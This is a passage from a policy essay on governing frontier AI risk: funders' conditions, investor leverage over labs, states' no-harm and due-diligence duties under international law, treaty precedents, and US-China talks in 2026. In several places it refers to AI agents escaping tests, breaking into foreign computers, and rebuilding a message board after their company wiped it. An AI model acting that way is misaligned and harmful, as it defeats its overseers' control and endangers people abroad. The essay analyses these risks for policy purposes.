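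Losing research funding was a serious penalty for academics. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave genetically altered cells to patients in Italy and Israel without the approval he needed. He lost federal grants as a result, even though he had treated the patients abroad.

The guidelines did not bind private companies, which had no such grants to lose. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone but passed none, so the agency asked companies to comply voluntarily. Many did, partly to avoid a law. In the 1978 race to produce human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard group had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory in England because it was using a natural human gene. The start-up Genentech and its partners won with a gene made from chemicals, which did not need the same containment.

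Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly closed this gap in 1977 by making the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. The NIH also now requires any institution that accepts its money for this kind of research to apply the guidelines to all such research it conducts, whoever funds it.

### The pause on virus research

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whether or not they had federal money. Testing naturally occurring viruses was exempt unless it was likely to have the same effect. The pause first stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue, including some developing ways to study MERS in animals.

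In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and instead required health officials to review experiments that might create a dangerous pandemic virus before funding them. They reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years. A broader policy was due to start on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a replacement policy. The order allowed violators to be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. It gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they missed the deadline.

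A case from 2022 shows that federal review of an experiment can depend on who pays for it. Researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result on mice. When the NIH asked why it had not reviewed the experiment, the university replied that it had not needed to ask for a review because it had not used federal money for the work. A university committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, so it got some outside scrutiny, but not from the federal government.

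### Putting conditions on AI money

An agency that pays for computing power at universities could require a review before academics publish methods for building more dangerous models. If it copied the NIH's approach, a single grant would bring the whole university under the rule. The agency could act within weeks, without waiting for Congress, but the next administration could drop the requirement just as quickly.

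The leading labs do not depend on research grants, and the best-funded ones can now finance themselves and turn down a private investor's terms too. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expects to net about $117 billion from the share sale. That is several times the payments due on its commitments in the first year.

Conditions last longer if funders write them into a lab's charter. When Anthropic listed, its Long-Term Benefit Trust kept the right to elect four directors, with no expiry date. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so funders should also check who can change the charter.

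OpenAI's prospective investors are in a stronger position because the company still wants their money. They could ask it to give an outside supervisor the power to stop a release, and to protect that power from any later change of ownership. A single investor who insisted on this might lose its place to a less demanding one, but if the largest few all asked for it, OpenAI would struggle to raise $30 billion without them. They should first get legal advice on whether they may coordinate.

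## What national governments owe

Governments can do things that labs, researchers and funders cannot. A lab that dislikes an investor's or supplier's conditions can look for a different investor or supplier, but it would have to move to escape a country's laws. Governments also have legal duties to one another, some of which may already cover AI.

### Powers that only states have

A government can force developers to do things they never agreed to. It can search a data centre, fine the owner or seize the computers. Licensing depends on this power, because a licence means little if nobody can stop developers who work without one. Governments can also grant permission. For example, only a legislature or a competition authority can remove the legal risk that labs face if they agree to slow down together.

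The third power is negotiation with other countries. Five American labs could limit their own training runs, but they could not commit China to anything, and they have no tariffs or export permits to bargain with. A treaty can also bind a country after the officials who signed it have left office.

A government has the most power over AI labs within its own borders, so the United States and China, which host most of the leading labs, have the heaviest duties. Countries with large data centres also have some of this power. If an American lab trains a model in a Gulf data centre, the host government can cut off the electricity and the American government can regulate the company.

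The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese authorities could therefore slow AI development almost everywhere by refusing export permits, although neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan hosts a leading lab. Their duty comes mainly from their capacity to help. The United States and China also have a duty because the danger comes from their territory.

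### Smelter fumes and sea mines

Under the no-harm rule of international law, a state must not let activities on its territory seriously damage other countries. The classic case concerns a lead and zinc smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A private company ran the smelter, but in 1935 the Canadian and American governments agreed to send the dispute to arbitration.

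According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage done between 1932 and 1937. Its second award, in 1941, addressed future harm and held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only to cases "of serious consequence", with "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal let the smelter stay open but made it monitor the weather and limit its emissions.

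Canada was responsible for controlling a private company, just as the United States would be responsible for controlling an AI lab. But the standard of evidence suited fumes that scientists had studied for years, and it would help little with a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

In the second case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, never established who had laid the mines, but it ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

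If American officials learned that a lab's agents were breaking into computers in Germany, a duty to warn the Germans would follow fairly directly from the case. The case offers less guidance if the officials do not know. The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from the close watch it kept on its coast, and said that control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. A government might therefore escape the duty by never asking its labs what they were doing.

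### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies rules for states, tried to close this gap. Its articles on preventing transboundary harm require a state to find out which activities on its territory could cause significant harm abroad, and to keep checking. Risk depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a state's ignorance does not excuse it. The articles cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster, and the latter closely fits the worst AI risks.

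A state that hosts a hazardous activity must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent harm to other countries or at least minimise the risk. The operator needs the state's prior authorisation, which the state must base on an assessment of that risk. If the operator breaks the conditions, the state must act, and if necessary withdraw its authorisation. Countries that might be harmed have a right to be involved in managing the risk but cannot veto the activity.

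The American executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out a compulsory licence for frontier models. If the articles applied to frontier AI, federal policy would clearly not meet them.

It is debatable whether they apply, because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude effects like those of one country's monetary policy on another. In its example of a weapons stockpile, they cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because that risk comes from the physical properties of the explosives, but not the risk that someone will decide to use the weapons in a war.

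An AI agent that escapes from a test and shuts down the ventilators in a foreign hospital resembles the accidental explosion. A criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack the hospital is more like the decision to go to war. The argument for covering escapes seems the better one because the ventilators do stop, although someone could object that software travelling down a cable is not physical in the way that fumes are.

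The articles are not a treaty either. The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They bind states only where they reflect customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The ICJ confirmed in 1996 that the basic duty of prevention is customary law, but the detailed rule on authorisation has weaker support.

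### How much care is enough

The duty of prevention is one of due diligence. A state must use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm across its borders. It does not have to guarantee success, but it may breach the duty through negligence even if no harm results.

Governments have argued about the standard of care since the nineteenth century. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a warship built near Liverpool for the Confederacy left port despite American warnings. As the *Alabama*, it captured or destroyed more than 60 merchant ships. Britain later told an arbitration tribunal that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued that care should be in proportion to the danger and to the power of the state concerned. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to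 amend its laws when they were insufficient. Britain paid $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships.

The argument America won now applies to America itself. Officials in Washington cannot excuse themselves to other countries by saying that Congress has not given them the power to regulate AI, because international law treats Congress as part of the same state.

The Commission describes the modern standard as the care expected of "a good Government". More dangerous activities need more care. Rich countries with strong institutions must do more than poor ones, but every government must monitor these activities to some extent. States must keep up with new technology, so rules that were adequate for the AI models of 2023 may now be inadequate. The operator is expected to pay for prevention and the state for supervision. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse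 polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough.

The duty still applies when the science is uncertain. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Commission treats such precaution as part of due diligence, within each state's capacity.

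For frontier AI, a diligent government would at least know who was training the most capable models on its territory. It would have those models tested for dangerous abilities, be able to stop a release, and have a way to warn other countries quickly. It would not need proof that a catastrophe was likely before doing any of this. But due diligence is proportional to the risk, so a small chance of minor harm would not justify closing a lab.

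### The climate opinion of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The American Society of International Law notes that it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's nearly 80 years. According to *Climate*, a summary from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), the judges affirmed that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and cooperate in good faith.

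States have to regulate private companies as well as their own activities, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*. The Court also rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence over other law, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). If general duties still apply alongside detailed treaties, they presumably also apply where there is no treaty, as with frontier AI.

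*A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, points out that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. A country can therefore complain about a breach without showing that it has suffered more than others. That would be useful with AI, since nobody can predict where an escaped model would cause damage.

The opinion is not binding, however, and it concerns the environment, so a court could extend its reasoning to AI but would not have to. The judges could also rely on decades of agreement among climate scientists, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether their systems could cause a catastrophe.

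### Must states already regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps and a conclusion:

1. AI might cause irreversible harm on an enormous scale, though nobody knows how likely this is.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
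3. The principle covers dangerous technologies as well as threats to the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats from private companies.
6. States must therefore regulate AI.

Step 1 is the easiest to accept. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey is poor evidence of how likely this is, but the argument requires only that the threat be credible, which the escapes of 2026 have made easier to show.

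Step 2 is disputed, as the article's footnotes show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend towards" making it part of customary law. The tribunal went further in 2024, when it said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but it was interpreting a treaty about the sea.

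Step 3 is weaker still. The article cites agreements on chemicals and food safety, and European court rulings that apply precaution to public health. Those rulings concern European law, which does not bind the United States or China. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks the precautionary principle applies only to the environment under general international law.

The fourth step depends on how one reads the Rio Declaration, which removes one excuse for inaction without specifying what a state must do. The jurist James Crawford thought the principle could be read as justifying regulation. Even this weaker reading helps a government that wants to restrict a dangerous model but fears a trade dispute, since trade judges have accepted that health policy may rest on a respected minority of scientific opinion. Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove their products are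 safe, but they concede that this reading does not have enough international support.

Critics of precaution object that it ignores the benefits lost through delay. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein has warned that strong precaution can forbid both regulation and inaction, because both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. For these he favours a large margin of safety, achieved at the lowest cost. This answers McGinnis well, but it also limits a state's duty. If testing and better security would reduce the danger as much as a ban, the state should choose the cheaper measures.

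For step 5, the article relies on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has also required states to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered threats from a sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. They do not mention that the committee found no violation of the right to life. It decided for the Islanders on other grounds, including their right to enjoy their culture.

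Human rights law also offers uncertain protection to people in other countries. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state can be responsible for serious damage abroad that originates on its territory. But in 2024 the European Court refused to apply this idea when six young people from Portugal sued more than 30 states over climate change. The United States is not a party to the American human rights convention, and China has not ratified the Covenant. The article argues, however, that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined these treaties.

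The conclusion is therefore easier to defend from the no-harm rule than from precaution as a separate principle, because the rule's due diligence standard already includes some precaution, applies to private companies, and protects people abroad. The right to life can support the claims of a state's own population.

Even so, the duty would leave governments a lot of choice. A state that did nothing about frontier AI would probably be in breach, but it would be hard to prove that a state with weak rules was. It would also be hard to find a court to hear the case, since neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general compulsory jurisdiction. For now, the argument is most useful to governments and campaigners who want a legal reason to press the two countries.

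### Acid rain, ozone and Chernobyl

Governments have often acted on dangers that cross borders before they could agree on a full treaty. In the 1960s and 1970s, Scandinavian scientists blamed sulphur from other countries for acidifying Scandinavian lakes. A shared network of monitoring stations began operating in 1977. Two years later, more than thirty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. It mainly committed them to do research, exchange information and try to reduce pollution, and it set no limits on emissions.

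In 1984, ten countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% without waiting for everyone else. The next year, 21 countries signed a protocol that made the same cut binding. Britain, one of the largest polluters, refused to join, but it accepted a stricter agreement in 1994. Shared measurements had made it harder for governments to deny where the sulphur came from.

Action on the ozone layer began with national bans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, while scientists were still debating how large the effect was. The bans did not solve the problem, because other uses of CFCs kept growing.

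The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe thinning of the ozone over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Members could not buy CFCs from nonmembers, so countries that refused to join lost some trade. By then American manufacturers supported international limits, partly because they feared stricter rules at home that would not bind their foreign competitors. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and every member of the UN eventually joined.

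The quickest agreement followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification in September, and it took effect in October, six months after the accident. The convention requires a state to tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, but lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took another eight years.

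States agreed on the notification convention quickly because it required little of them, and nothing until an accident happened. It did not make any reactor safer. A similar agreement on AI would be a good first step, but governments can only report what they know. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of the company wiping it, so labs would need to report to their governments within hours.

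Ozone is a more hopeful precedent for stronger limits, though AI is harder to limit. Companies had substitutes for CFC sprays, such as pumps, and few manufacturers made the chemicals. A company that wants a frontier model has no obvious substitute. Inspectors also cannot find out what a lab is training by sampling the air.

### Dividing the duties between countries

The Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention, both from 1992, say that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must help with a shared problem, but those that did more to cause it or have more money and technology must do more. The idea has legal weight. ASIL reports that the ICJ, in its climate opinion, said parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in accordance with these differing responsibilities and capabilities.

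The Montreal Protocol had already put the idea into practice. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet its limits, and from 1990 a fund paid them to switch to other chemicals. China and India joined the protocol soon after governments agreed on the fund. Climate negotiators had more trouble applying the idea. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it, partly because China had no target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, all countries are asked to submit a plan, and each chooses its own.

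A division between rich and poor countries would work badly for AI. China counts as a developing country under the climate treaties, but it hosts several of the world's leading AI companies. History also matters less than it does for climate change, because carbon dioxide from a century ago is still warming the planet, whereas most of the danger from AI comes from current and future models. It would be better to divide responsibility, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest, by each actor's real control over the technology, access to information and ability to respond. Applied to countries, this might give the following division.

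| | Why it has a duty | What it should do first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hosts most of the leading labs and many of their data centres | Make testing compulsory, report incidents abroad and offer talks on limits |
| China | Hosts leading developers of open-weight models | Test models before anyone can download them, and report incidents abroad |
| European Union | Has a large market and legal powers over models sold there, and is home to ASML | Use those powers, and share the results of its evaluations |
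| States without labs | Contribute little to the danger but would suffer from it | Protect hospitals and power grids, report incidents and refuse to shelter developers who are avoiding rules elsewhere |

The first two rows differ because the American government can still order a lab to withdraw a closed model, while nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. China's tests therefore have to come earlier. The European Union hosts fewer leading labs but has the strongest law, so it cannot leave the problem to the United States and China.

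States without labs have the smallest share of responsibility, but they can easily acquire a larger one. If a small country attracts a developer by promising not to ask about safety, it becomes a source of the danger and takes on the duties that come with that. A poor country has to do less, but it still has a duty. Richer states should pay for some of the work, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies to be available to more countries. They also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks and rehearse for emergencies.

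### Diplomacy in September 2026

AI was a main subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. OpenAI had just called for an international coalition on AI safety under American leadership (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Sam Altman then told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Altman and Dario Amodei warned at the UN that AI systems could escape human control or get into the wrong hands (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

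Altman cannot have meant the first remark literally if OpenAI is to keep building frontier models. Amodei admits that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero". A standard would have to specify how much risk is too much and who decides.

The Security Council was a sensible place to ask because it can bind every country without a new treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could also order them to secure dangerous AI models against theft. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so both would have to agree first.

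The United States and China made a small start on September 25, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, while China's State Council said it would happen in November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

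The announcements do not define an incident, and officials who have to decide whether to call Beijing will need a clear definition of what to report. The governments also have not settled on a common name for the technology, though this matters little in itself. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese statement still calls it AI.

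A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl at least created a duty to report. The United States and China could add a similar duty to their channel, with a deadline and a list of events that must be reported, such as an agent breaking into computers in the other country.

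Chinese officials have sounded more worried about AI than President Trump has. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that it must develop under human control. Druzin and colleagues quote China's representative at a 2023 international AI summit in Britain, who called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable".

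These warnings are weak evidence that China would accept limits, because a government that is behind in a race has a reason to recommend caution to the leader. But they do make it harder to claim that China would never discuss the subject, and the United States could easily test how serious the warnings are by proposing mutual inspections.

### If restraint helps a rival

Many American officials and executives fear that if a country slows down, a worse one will take the lead. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. A Chinese official could make much the same argument about the United States.

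The worry is reasonable, because a government with a large lead in AI might use it to dominate others, and in the simple model of two labs, each side may race even when both would prefer to slow down. But much of what governments owe would not slow their labs. Requiring labs to protect their models from theft preserves a country's lead. Officials can report an incident to other countries by telephone. If the law let officials inspect labs, the inspections would take some staff time, but the officials would also learn more about the technology their own armed forces may come to depend on.

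Compulsory reviews before release take time, but how much they shrink a country's lead depends on how its rival makes progress. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and each review delays their next model by two months. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, four reviews use up the lead. But if half of Chinese progress comes from imitating American models, each delay also slows Chinese labs by a month, and the lead lasts for eight reviews. These figures are invented, but officials who cite the race with China as a reason to oppose a safety rule should be able to supply real ones.

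A lead also does not protect a country from its own models. If an American lab loses control of an agent, American hospitals may be the first to suffer, even if Chinese labs are far behind. The argument for racing is therefore weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control AI than if it is what a rival government would do with it.

The no-harm rule requires a government to keep dangerous systems on its own territory under control, whatever others do. Canada could not have excused the smoke from its Trail smelter by pointing to smoke from an American one. Like a lab, a government has a better claim to wait for its rivals before joining a general slowdown, but if it waits, it should say publicly what it would accept from them and what it would do in return.

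Export controls make such an offer harder to believe, because the country asking for cooperation is also trying to hold the other back. But the two policies are compatible. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union and still signed arms-control and air-pollution agreements with it. The United States could keep its controls and offer to relax some of them if inspectors confirmed that both countries were testing their most capable models before release.
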